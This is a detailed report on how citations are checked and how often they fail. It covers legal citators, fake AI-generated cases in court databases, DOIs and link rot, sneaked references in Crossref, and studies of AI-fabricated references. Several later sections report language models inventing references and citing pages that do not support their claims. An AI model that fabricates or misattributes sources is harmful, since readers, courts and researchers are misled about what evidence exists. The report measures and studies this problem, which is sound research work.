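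BCite accounts for much of the three-way disagreement. Because it fails 72 percent of the time, all three citators can be right together at most 28 percent of the time. For a lawyer who uses Shepard's or KeyCite, their failure rate of about a third matters more.

Most of the negative treatment in the sample was mild, so even that rate does not mean that a third of the cases without a warning are bad law. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, later obtained the full citing opinion for 239 of Hellyer's relationships. In 156 of them the later court had only limited or distinguished the earlier case, while in 30 it had overruled or reversed the case or recognised that another court had done so. Labelling a criticised case "questioned" will seldom hurt anyone. But Hellyer's method could not find negative treatment that all three citators had missed, so the true rate of omissions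 may be higher.

The serious errors are more worrying, although the sample contains few of them. It included four cases that the Supreme Court later overruled. Each citator gave at least one of them a label other than overruled, and one citator did so for three. Niedringhaus adds that such a mistake can lead to wrong labels on other cases.

Hellyer's judgments are one reader's, and a vendor could dispute some of them. But he marked relationships as ambiguous where reasonable experts might differ, and Demir and Canbaz counted 329 that were not ambiguous. It is hard to dispute his other answer, quoted in Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), that at least one citator conflicts with another for almost 90 percent of the negative labels. If nobody can say which is right, the labels are only opinions that the citators present as fact.

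Kirschenfeld had earlier asked whether a fixed vocabulary helps. Shepard's editors choose from a list of phrases with published definitions, while KeyCite's labels mostly follow the court's wording. He started with 116 cases with a yellow flag in KeyCite. For 31 of them, both citators listed the same later decision as the most negative, and in 14 of those their labels were the same or nearly the same. He read the other 17 and judged Shepard's label accurate in 11 and KeyCite's in 9.

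A difference of two cases is too small to show that either vocabulary is better, as Kirschenfeld more or less concedes. The 17 cases were the ones in which the labels differed, so neither score is an overall accuracy rate. Westlaw did not define its phrases, so he had to write his own definitions with the help of dictionaries.

His result on the signals is clearer. In the 116 cases, KeyCite's yellow flag stood for 18 phrases. Shepard's yellow triangle stood for four, and two of them, "criticized by" and "distinguished by", accounted for 35 of the 37 cases marked with the triangle. A lawyer can therefore learn more from the triangle than from the flag without opening the report.

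Labelling is hard partly because courts do not always say how they are treating a precedent. *Brandenburger v. Thompson* and other decisions had accepted a legal theory that the Supreme Court later disapproved. A trial court then listed these decisions and noted the Supreme Court's disapproval. KeyCite labelled this "disagreed with by", although the trial court had expressed no disagreement of its own. Shepard's used "questioned by", its phrase for a case whose validity is in doubt because of later events, and Kirschenfeld judged that correct.

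Sometimes it is unclear whether a case has been overruled. The official list in GPO's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) warns that some overrulings "must be deduced from the principles of related cases", so opinions will differ. The UIUC Law Library gives the example of *Davis v. Beason*, which a federal appeals court treated as overruled, at least in part, 12 years before the Supreme Court did so in *Romer v. Evans*. During those 12 years, a citator editor had to decide how much weight to give the appeals court's view.

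### Later tests, and the vendors' own

Demir and Canbaz tested how well several language models from 2025 could do the labelling, using Hellyer's judgments on the 239 relationships as the answer key. With five broad categories, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave an acceptable answer 79.1 percent of the time, though answering "limited or distinguished" every time would have scored 65 percent. It identified 70 percent of the treatments that invalidated a case. With 16 finer labels, GPT-5-mini scored best, at 67.7 percent.

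Both models are small and well behind the current ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The test was also easier than a citator's whole job, because the commercial products had already found the relationships.

Gao tested still older models for the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that is building an open citator. The test set of about 1,000 records included 149 Supreme Court opinions known to be overruled. The software located each citation and gave the model the six sentences before it and the six after. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more than 90 percent of the overrulings, but at least one in five of its flags was wrong. An editor could work with that rate of false flags, since each takes a few minutes to dismiss, whereas an overruled case that goes unflagged may end up in a brief.

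Other comparisons come from companies with a commercial interest in the result. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) reports the company's own study of 1,000 cases, in which Shepard's showed a signal for 98.7 percent and KeyCite a flag for 22.7 percent. Most of the difference comes from Shepard's green and blue signals, which are not warnings. Shepard's showed a warning (red, orange or yellow) for 26.6 percent. It gave red signals to 2.6 percent of the cases and KeyCite gave them to 2.4 percent, but the company does not report whether these were the same cases. Nobody checked whether any signal was right, so the study measures how often each product flags a case, not how accurately. A LexisNexis advertisement nevertheless bases the claim "3x more accurate" on a similar count.

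Filevine, a legal software company that launched a rival citator in 2026, compared Westlaw and Lexis on a single case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Legal Tech Monitor reports that Filevine's product manager found 28 negative opinions on Westlaw and 13 on Lexis, with an overlap of about 41 percent. He concluded that subscribers to either service might be missing opinions. But the overlap is consistent with 12 shared opinions out of 29 in total, in which case a Westlaw subscriber would have missed one and a Lexis subscriber 16.

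An independent 2013 study supports his general point. Susan Nevelow Mart, a law library director, compared the two citators' results for particular points of law in 90 cases and found that only about a third overlapped. Many of the results that only one citator returned were relevant. She recommended using several research tools, which is good advice for people who can afford them.

### A fake case enters the databases

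These tests all assume that the decisions in the database are real, an assumption that briefly failed in June 2023. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel of the federal court in Manhattan ruled on sanctions for lawyers who had cited cases invented by AI. His order discussed the fake cases by name and attached a copy of one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, watermarked with a warning not to cite it.

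Westlaw and Lexis both added the full text of the fake opinion along with the order. They also added links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. A librarian who was watching both databases that night describes what happened in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with an image of the opinion and added disclaimers, so people could still view it but the databases no longer treated it as a case.

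By mid-2026 both companies had a routine for such decisions. Westlaw's editors added a note near the top, usually within a day or two. In it they explained that the decision discussed unverified citations, probably from AI tools, and that links to them were unavailable. Lexis was introducing a new notice with a pink triangle and planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see what was wrong with it.

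Links had been the harder problem because a fabricated case can carry the volume and page of a real one, and both databases had occasionally linked the fake name to that real case. The new Lexis system quarantines suspected fabrications so that the software does not link them to anything. The two databases still differ in coverage, and on 5 June 2026 Lexis had warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Only one other court has cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer, and neither database links the name.

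These warnings appear only where a court has noticed a fabrication and written about it. If a judge relied on an invented case without realising it, neither procedure would flag the decision.

### What citators depend on

Each case has a fixed citation, which lets a lawyer look it up in seconds and also helps expose invented cases. Filevine's brief checker, a separate product from its citator, flagged "Renschler v. Yosh, 909 F. Supp. 2d 1197" because no case of that name appeared in its database for that set of reports. Garfield, by contrast, had to invent code numbers for journals and articles before he could draft an entry, and he hoped that journals would one day assign such numbers themselves.

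A case's absence from a collection is good evidence of fabrication only if the collection is nearly complete. Adair claimed that Shepard's covered every reported case in the country, however old. Demir and Canbaz searched CourtListener, the Free Law Project's free database, for the citing decisions in 329 citation relationships and retrieved 239. The other 90 were either absent or had citations that the database could not resolve, so a checker that treated every failed search as a fabrication would have wrongly flagged them.

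Labels cost more to produce than addresses because someone has to read the decisions. Gao describes publishers hiring "armies of lawyers" for this and charging premium prices. Lawyers pay partly because they cannot safely skip the check. Niedringhaus writes that she and many other teachers and judges have warned that failing to use a citator could lead to anything from a scolding in court to disciplinary action or a malpractice claim. Kirschenfeld adds that, regardless of the citator's flag, a lawyer who cites a case without reading it almost certainly breaches the professional duty of competence.

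That reading is also the only safeguard against a support error, because a citator compares a decision with later decisions and never checks whether a brief describes it fairly. Legal Tech Monitor gives examples that Filevine's brief checker found in filings where courts had already identified problems. One brief cited *Watson v. State of California* for the claim that a statute imposes a duty to summon medical care, but the opinion holds that the statute gives broad immunity, and Watson lost. Another claimed that the Eleventh Circuit had ruled against employers' "100% healed" policies, but the opinion mentions those words only as coming from the plaintiff, who was asking to return to full duty. Both opinions are real, and either could have a clean record in Shepard's and KeyCite.

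## What do DOIs and reference registries make checkable, and what do they leave out?

A web address, unlike a volume and page number, works only as long as the site's owner keeps the page there. Zittrain, Albert and Lessig (2014), in *Perma*, tested the 555 links they found in US Supreme Court opinions going back to 1996. In June 2013, servers returned a page for 353 of them. Research assistants checked each of those pages against the opinion that cited it and found that only 277 links, about half of the 555, still led to the cited material.

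The other 76 would have passed an automated test. Most redirected to another page, often a home page, or showed an error message that the server reported as a normal page. Justice Alito had cited one website in a 2011 opinion, and someone later used its address to post a message about how quickly web citations disappear. Changes to a page that still loads are harder to spot. A 2009 opinion cited the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's website for the number of its stations. The corporation updates that number without dating the change, so a reader who finds a different figure can't tell whether the court made a mistake.

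The same authors report that over 70 percent of the links in three Harvard law journals had failed, which seems too high. They hand-checked extra links that had returned errors, to get enough examples of each kind, and apparently did not correct the total for this. Weighting their results by how common each response was among all the links gives a failure rate of about 55 to 61 percent, depending on the journal.

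### Recent figures

The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that 38 percent of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) reexamines Pew's full sample of 5.4 million addresses from 2013 to 2023. About 26 percent were dead. The archive had copies of more than half of those, so roughly one address in ten had neither a live page nor an archived copy. These counts rely on server responses alone, so they miss the kind of failure Zittrain and his co-authors found by hand.

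Macgregor and Davidson (2026), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion*, found that more than a fifth of European repositories were dead, although university repositories were supposed to be a safer place to store papers and data for the long term. About 12,000 scholarly works cite material in the dead repositories. Some of those works were published after the repository they cited had gone, which Macgregor and Davidson call "dead on arrival" referencing.

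The literature on link rot contains citation errors. Macgregor and Davidson cite a 2014 study by Klein and colleagues as finding that a fifth of links had rotted, but that study's title gives the figure as one in five *articles*. Miller (2024), in *Rotting Research*, cites a study by Król and Zdonek as finding that 70 percent of "articles" in the *Harvard Law Review* were broken, which looks like a garbled version of the Harvard figure for links.

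### From a deposited record to a title

A DOI identifies a work rather than its location. It has a prefix and a suffix separated by a slash, as in 10.1000/34004JFR, an example from the DOI Foundation's *Operating Procedures*. The prefix always begins with 10, and a registration agency assigns it to a publisher or to one of the publisher's brands. The publisher chooses the suffix.

Crossref is the main registration agency for scholarly publications. To register an article, a publisher sends Crossref the article's DOI and current web address, along with details such as the title, authors, journal and date. Most publishers also send the reference list.

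When a reader clicks a DOI, the request goes to the Handle System, a general lookup service for identifiers. The DOI Foundation's *Resolution* explains that the service returns the current data held for the identifier, usually a web address, which the browser then opens. When a publisher moves to a new site, it changes the address in the record, and every old citation works again.

Software can also use the same DOI to get the record itself, with the registered title and authors, instead of the article's page. It does this by adding a line to its request that names the format it wants. This method is called content negotiation. According to Crossref's *Content negotiation*, the requester doesn't need to know which agency registered the DOI, because several agencies support the method. For a reference with a DOI, a program can therefore use one request to answer the first two of the six questions,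 whether the source exists and whether its details match.

### A working DOI for the wrong paper

Suppose Harrow and Lind's invented article on walking and falls has the DOI 10.99999/nja.2019.204, and the health writer ends it with 240 instead of 204. The link works but opens a paper by Costa about hip protectors in nursing homes. A checker that tests only whether the DOI resolves will pass the reference.

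A better checker retrieves the registered record and compares it with the citation. Here neither the title nor the authors match, which could mean that the writer mistyped the DOI or that the whole reference is invented. The checker then searches for the cited title. If it finds a record for Harrow and Lind with a different DOI, the reference has a bibliographic error. If it finds nothing, a person should check the reference.

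İlter used this procedure on 9,281 references in survey papers about language models. Among the real works with faulty identifiers, 19 had a DOI that led to a different work and 5 had an ordinary DOI that did not resolve, so testing only for dead DOIs would have missed most of the faulty DOIs.

ISBNs have some protection against this kind of error. The last digit of a 13-digit ISBN is chosen so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a total ending in zero. One mistyped digit always breaks this rule, so software can reject the number without looking it up. A DOI has no check digit, and almost any suffix is well formed.

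This makes fabricated references look better too. One of the fabrications İlter found credits a real method called REPE to three invented authors and places it at the wrong conference. Its DOI is correctly formed and has the right prefix for that conference. Even looking up the DOI would not necessarily expose a fabrication, since the false Self-Refine reference described earlier carried the real paper's identifier. Comparing that reference's authors with the registered record would have exposed it.

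### References without a DOI

Guenci, Heibi and colleagues (2025), in *A pipeline for matching bibliographic references with incomplete metadata*, count more than 698 million references that arrived at Crossref without a DOI, nearly 39 percent of 1.8 billion. Crossref searches its own records for these works. If it finds a match, it adds the DOI and a tag showing that Crossref supplied it. If the first search fails, Crossref tries again later, according to its *Cited by participation*.

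Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time* describes an early test of one way to do this. The software puts the whole reference into a search engine, takes the best few results, and scores each one against the reference before accepting or rejecting it. Crossref drew 2,000 references that publishers had submitted as plain text without a DOI, and worked out the right answer for each, largely by hand:

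| | Right record returned | Wrong record returned | No record returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work has a Crossref record (1,194) | 1,129 | 7 | 58 |
| Work has no Crossref record (806) | n/a | 15 | 791 |

When the software returned a record, it was right 98 percent of the time. It was wrong more often when it found no record, since 58 of those 849 works, about 7 percent, were in the database. Some of these errors came from incomplete records, others from typing mistakes or from two references run together. An AI citation may fail to match for the same reasons.

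The 15 false matches matter because a false match can make a fabricated reference look genuine. Matching software has to tolerate small errors, or it would miss every reference with a misspelt name. But a chimeric reference looks like a citation of a real paper with a few errors, so the software can link it to that paper. In March 2026 Crossref announced a change to its matching to reduce incorrect links.

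### Do DOIs last?

Miller used a program to test the links in journal articles and found 37 percent of the DOIs broken, compared with 36 percent of links overall. Some of those DOIs may have worked, because publishers' websites often block automated requests and Miller doesn't mention accounting for this. The figures may therefore not show that DOIs are as unreliable as ordinary web addresses.

Rao and colleagues had the same problem when they tested addresses cited by AI systems. Depending on the model, 6.6 to 17 percent of the addresses returned a "forbidden" response, mostly from academic publishers. When they retested a sample of these with software that behaves more like a real browser, 99.7 percent were live. Another study that Miller cites found 33 percent of DOIs inaccessible from inside a research institution's network and 51.7 percent from outside it. A DOI's registration doesn't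 depend on the reader's network, so the difference must come from access.

Preservation is a more serious weakness. Martin Eve, who worked at Crossref, found that 28 percent of the articles with DOIs in his sample appeared to be in no archive. Most of them may be online today, but if their publishers close, the DOIs may have no copy to lead to.

### How news of a retraction travels

The nearest scientific equivalent of a citator's warning is a retraction notice, which the journal publishes and registers with Crossref, naming the article it concerns. Many publishers put a Crossmark button on their web pages and PDFs. Clicking it shows whether the publisher has registered a correction or retraction, so readers can check for updates even from a PDF saved years ago. If the publisher never registered the notice, Crossmark won't show it.

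Retraction Watch, a blog run by journalists, filled many of these gaps by collecting notices in its own database. Crossref acquired the database in 2023 and made it public. Software can now use a reference's DOI to check for a retraction without visiting the publisher's site. The task keeps growing. Miller cites a *Nature* count of more than 10,000 retractions in 2023.

Authors still cite papers that have been retracted. In *Continued use of retracted papers* (2021), Hsiao and Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction, and only 5.4 percent acknowledged the retraction. Some authors had probably finished writing before the notice appeared, but that can hardly explain most of the omissions. Often the notice was available and the authors didn't look it up.

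### Missing and faulty records

Many sources have no DOI. Crossref says it cannot match manuals, blog posts, some journals' articles, or works registered with other agencies. Coverage is also thin for older books and much scholarship in languages other than English. Zittrain and his co-authors rejected DOIs for the open web as impractical, because bloggers, newspapers and site owners would have to register their pages and keep the records up to date. DOIs and their registries therefore can't be used to check an AI answer's citation of a news story or a government web page.

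Indexes have noticeable gaps even in a field that publishes nearly everything online. İlter found 19 real scholarly works that were missing from the indexes he searched automatically, compared with 13 fabrications in the same set. He also found that the Association for Computing Machinery displays some unregistered identifiers that look like DOIs. These begin with 10.5555 and never resolve, so a citation that copies one accurately from the publisher's site will fail a DOI check.

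When a record exists, it is only as good as the metadata the publisher sent. Crossref says in its published principles that "we don't curate or clean up the metadata in any way". Bad data can reach authors through reference managers and other tools. One survey paper credited a 2023 *Nature* feature to "Jo, A." instead of its two authors. The feature's illustrator is Paweł Jońca, and İlter suspects that software took the name from the picture credit.

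### Sneaked references

This trust in publishers also allows a kind of fraud. In May 2022, researchers noticed an article less than two months old that had 107 citations but only 62 downloads. Google Scholar showed none of the citations. Most of them came from three journals of one Indian publisher, Technoscience Academy, and when the researchers opened the citing articles, they could not find the references to the article.

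Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaked references*, found that someone had added references to the records sent to Crossref without adding them to the articles. One article listed 7 references, but its Crossref record had 47. Dimensions, a commercial database that draws on Crossref, listed 13 sneaked references for it and none of the 7 real ones. Across the three journals, at least 5,978 of the 65,836 registered references were sneaked, and they mainly benefited two authors. The publisher later removed the sneaked references at Crossref's request.

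A second case was much larger. In July 2024 a reader noticed that an article already had 237 citations after three months. Screening software had flagged it for "tortured phrases", the odd wording that often results when someone disguises copied text. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, then compared the journal's PDFs with its Crossref records. They found 80,205 sneaked references in 2,782 records, all citing the same journal. One article gained 6,059 citations this way, although the databases counted only some of them. OpenAlex, a free index, showed about 1,800.

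One of their methods searches the article's text for the string most similar to each registered reference. If that string is less than 60 percent similar, the reference is probably not in the article. A second method finds the last reference that appears in both the PDF and the record, and counts every later reference in the record as sneaked. The two methods' totals of sneaked references differed by less than 1 percent.

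Finding sneaked references in one suspicious journal is much easier than measuring how common they are. Besançon and colleagues also compared the number of references in the PDF and in Crossref for 47 million articles. About 4.2 million had clearly fewer in the PDF, but the software that reads PDFs often misses references, and some articles list theirs in a separate supplement. The scan could not distinguish these cases from manipulation.

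Not every extra reference is fraudulent. The *International Journal of Laser Dentistry* seems to have sent Crossref the same list of 155 references for every article, replacing only the first few entries with the article's real references. Even for the 80,205, the researchers could not rule out a malfunction.

Sneaked references create false citations between real articles. They don't make a nonexistent work look real, but a person or program that treats a high citation count as a sign of reliability will overrate the articles that receive them.

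### Index entries for works that nobody wrote

Invented works can also get entries in Google Scholar, as Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The service extracts references from the papers it indexes and searches for a document that matches each one. When it finds none, it may create an entry from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION" and usually without a link to a text. Many such entries describe real works that are not online, but entries created from fabricated references also collect citations.

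Tay describes a nonexistent paper on education policy that had 43 citations. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, which suggests that the mistake began with a human author. But Tay concedes that these papers come from such poor sources that the dates may be false.

The entry is only one way an error spreads. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it said the paper existed and pointed to a journal web page that cited it. A student could make the same mistake. Library software can make matters worse by turning a reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with a button for requesting a copy.

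According to Tay, two other indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, appear to show only references that they can match to a work they have indexed, so a fabricated reference gets no entry, though they may still match it to a similar real paper. Anyone checking whether a work exists should therefore look at where its entry came from. A record deposited by a publisher is good evidence that the work exists, but an entry compiled from reference lists shows only that somebody cited it.

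### Did identifiers reduce support errors?

A Crossref record contains no evidence about whether Harrow and Lind found a quarter fewer falls. A DOI could still reduce support errors indirectly, because authors are more likely to read a source they can open with one click. But Baethge and Jergas found no trend in support errors in medical journals between 1985 and 2024, which suggests that easier access since Crossref began work in 2000 has not made authors much more careful.

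That is weak evidence that identifiers made no difference, because the data are too scattered to rule out a slow improvement. The DOI also arrived together with online journals and reference managers, which made it easier both to read a source and to copy a reference without reading it. These effects could have cancelled each other out.

The pooled estimate for support errors is still near one in six, which is evidence that identifiers did not come close to eliminating them. If they had, recent studies would report rates of one or two percent.

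## How often do AI citations fail, and in what way?

Published estimates of faulty AI citations range from about 1 in 24,000 to more than 9 in 10, mostly because researchers measure three different things. Some ask a model for references and count how many don't exist. Others count invented references in published papers or court filings, after an author could have removed them. Still others open the pages an AI system cites and judge whether they support the text.

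### References that models invent when asked

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and checked the resulting 69,557 citations against three scholarly databases. The share without a confirmed match ranged from 11.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

Many of the references that Naser counts as hallucinated are real. The matching software scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and confirmed those that scored at least 80. A reference with the exact title, the wrong year and half of the authors could score about 70 and count as hallucinated, although a reader could still find the paper. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 of them real.

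If that middle group counts as real, the range falls to between 9.3 and 23.8 percent, and the overall rate for all ten models falls from 42 to 17 percent. The spot check suggests that the headline rates are more than double the true ones, although Naser describes them as conservative.

Some of Naser's comparisons also hold under the looser count. GPT-5-mini invented fewer references than the older GPT-4o-mini (9.3 against 16.7 percent), but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more than Haiku 3.5 (22.8 against 19.2 percent), so newer models do not always invent fewer references. Naser gives only the strict rates by subject, 27 percent in AI research and 50 percent in structural engineering. All ten models also did worse when the prompt asked for "recent" references instead of "seminal" ones. Both results fit the explanation that models recall heavily cited works best. An earlier study that Naser reviews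 found the same pattern within psychiatry, where GPT-4o fabricated 6 percent of its references on major depression but 28 to 29 percent on less familiar disorders.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues write in *GHOSTCITE* (2026) that models "stitch" such references together from likely parts, and Naser's data show signs of this. About three-quarters of the references that failed even the looser test were still recognisably close to a real title. Models also tended to invent different references each time they answered the same prompt. Of the references that appeared in only one of three runs, 29 percent matched a real work, compared with 89 percent of those that appeared in at least two.

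Similar tests give even higher rates. Xu and colleagues collected 375,440 computer science references from 13 models and report hallucination rates from 14 percent (DeepSeek) to 95 percent (Hunyuan). In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) tested four models without search and could match fewer than half of each model's references. They classified 36 to 61 percent as "unresolved", and when they examined 100 references, they found that a substantial fraction of the unresolved ones, but not all, were fabricated. Restricting the publication years made the models much less accurate, but their references were still perfectly formatted.

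These rates all apply to requests for references. Naser also asked the ten models the same questions without requesting references, and found no formal citations in 3,030 answers.

### Court cases from free chatbots

Legal citations are easier to score, because a volume and page number either leads to the named case or doesn't. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each once been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener and Westlaw. The hallucination rate was around 25 percent for GPT-3.5, fell to 1.23 percent for the best GPT-4o release in 2024, and rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

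Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* counts a citation as hallucinated if the case does not exist or if the volume and page belong to a different case. A typing error can therefore make a citation count as hallucinated. The paper mentions a human-written brief from before ChatGPT that cited *Vela v. City of Houston* at 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. The count excludes real cases cited for something they do not say.

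The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but it concerns the default models for free users, which are seldom a company's strongest. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less well known. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited had later been cited more than 500 times, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. A clerk therefore has more citations to look up and is less likely to recognise them.

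None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, and in most of them the models worked from memory. The results are a fair guide to what a student or litigant got from a free chatbot in 2025, but weak evidence about current research agents that copy their references from pages they have found.

### Inventions that reach published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Zhao above) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN (social science) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

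Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that could not be found, rather than trying to decide which individual references were invented. Their software searched for each title in an index built from two large databases, set aside entries that are not academic works, such as web pages, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail a search like this. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. The researchers attribute the excess over the old level to AI.

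By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.21 percent on bioRxiv, 1.91 percent on SSRN and 0.27 percent in PubMed Central. The projected total for 2025 is 146,932 invented references, assuming that the trends continued through December. Nearly two-thirds of the August estimate comes from PubMed Central, where only a 10 percent sample of papers was checked, so the projection depends heavily on that sample.

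If anything else made references harder to match after 2022, this method would count the extra unmatched references as hallucinations too. But the excess is larger in papers whose wording suggests AI assistance, and in the arXiv subfields where such papers are common, which is good evidence that AI accounts for much of it. The method also misses some hallucinations, because the software compares only titles and so accepts a reference that attaches invented authors to a real title.

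Most affected papers had only a few unmatched references among many good ones, which makes the fabricated ones hard for a reviewer to notice. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85 percent of the fabricated references remained.

Topaz and colleagues found far fewer when they audited PubMed Central for a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, they found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025, and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. Across the whole period they counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch gives 4,406, apparently by swapping two digits.)

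Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Topaz and colleagues classified individual references, with the help of an AI system that they validated on 500 records. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) points out that they also checked only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, which were 97.1 million of the 125.6 million in their papers. Their overall rate works out to about 4 fabrications per 100,000 checked references. For 2025 alone, it was roughly 8 per 100,000, if affected papers that year had the usual number of fabrications and checkable references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive in August 2025 is 270 per 100,000, more than thirty times that 2025 rate.

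The two results could both be right. Topaz and colleagues left out 23 percent of the references, and these are the most likely to be invented, since a fabricated work has no identifier of its own. If about 1.2 percent of them were fabricated, the overall rate would match Zhao and colleagues' estimate. Nobody has yet published a hand check of this group, so the rate in biomedical journals could be anywhere between the two estimates.

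### Inventions at AI conferences

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three language-processing conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP). Software flagged references that were listed as being on arXiv or in the field's own proceedings but matched no known title, and the researchers then checked these by hand. They found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28 percent) and 275 papers from 2025 (2.59 percent). At EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the six meetings, the share was 3.7 percent.

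The researchers stopped checking a paper once they had found one invented reference, so the study gives no rate per reference, but its figures do allow a range. The software flagged 2,804 of the 445,933 references in the 2025 papers. At least 275 references, or 0.06 percent, were invented, and this method could have found at most 0.63 percent, the share that was flagged.

Xu and colleagues audited eight other conferences on AI and computer security, including NeurIPS, from 2020 to 2025. They confirmed 739 invalid references among 2.2 million, or 34 per 100,000. The rate in 2025 was 81 percent above the average for 2020 to 2024. But AI can't be responsible for all 739, because "invalid" includes severe errors in references to real works and the audit begins almost three years before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero, which sells AI detection software, separately reported 100 new hallucinations in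 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers, but a rate can't be calculated without the total number of references.

İlter found 13 fabrications among 9,012 checkable references in AI survey papers. This result replaced a retracted figure of 17 percent. Eleven of the 13 came from two of the 50 papers, so adding or removing one careless author would have changed the rate noticeably.

| Papers | Invented references per 100,000 |
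|---|---|
| PubMed Central, 2025 (only references with an identifier) | about 8 |
| PubMed Central, early 2026 (only references with an identifier) | about 13 |
| AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 (includes severe errors) | 34 |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | at least 62 |
| AI survey papers | 144 |
| bioRxiv, August 2025 (estimated excess) | 210 |
| PubMed Central, August 2025 (estimated excess) | 270 |
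| arXiv, August 2025 (estimated excess) | 390 |
| SSRN, August 2025 (estimated excess) | 1,910 |

Even the SSRN estimate is far below the 17 percent of references that Naser's ten models invented when asked for them. Authors find most of their references without a model, and they probably remove some of a model's inventions before submitting. The audits can't separate these two effects because nobody knows how many of a paper's references came from a model.

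### Inventions that courts have caught

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, the best-known list of court cases involving material invented by AI. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An accusation by the other side isn't enough, and the list can't include fake citations that nobody noticed.

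His entry for *Mata v. Avianca* classifies the errors as ten instances of fabricated case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one of false quotation. So his list also covers some support errors, those where a judge read the cited decision and objected.

One researcher's count of cases involving hallucinations in legal filings rose from 1,455 in May 2026 to 2,334 by late November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). These people usually don't subscribe to a legal database where they could look up a case.

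New cases have become less frequent, although the total can only grow. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. This decline contrasts with what Liu and colleagues wrote in June, that such filings were growing steadily and the problem was not correcting itself. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. But the decline may be partly an artefact, since he may still find older decisions, and judges who have seen many fake citations may no longer write about each one.

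Charlotin himself thinks there aren't many cases, all things considered. US federal courts alone had 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025, so 2,334 decisions worldwide in about three and a half years is a small number. But nobody has counted the citations in those filings or checked a random sample of them, so there is no rate per citation to compare with the audits of papers.

### Real pages that do not support the text

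A system with search mostly cites pages that exist. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models search the web and write research reports, and then tested every citation in three ways. They checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the topic of the sentence, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Links worked more than 94 percent of the time for 12 of the 14 models. Support was much less reliable:

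| Model | Working links | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much two models could search, from 2 to 150 tool calls (requests to search or open a page). As the number of calls rose, support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links still worked and the cited pages were still on topic. They suggest that a model that has retrieved more passages is more likely to mix them up and credit a fact to the wrong source.

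### How far to trust the support scores

Several design choices probably make the citations look less supportive than a human reader would judge them to be. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software attached it to every preceding sentence that had no citation of its own. If a paragraph made a general remark, gave two facts, drew an inference and ended with a link, the software would test all four sentences against the linked page, although the writer may have meant the link for only the two facts.

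It also tested each source separately, so if a sentence compares sales in France and Germany and cites one page for each country, both citations can fail because neither page supports the whole sentence.

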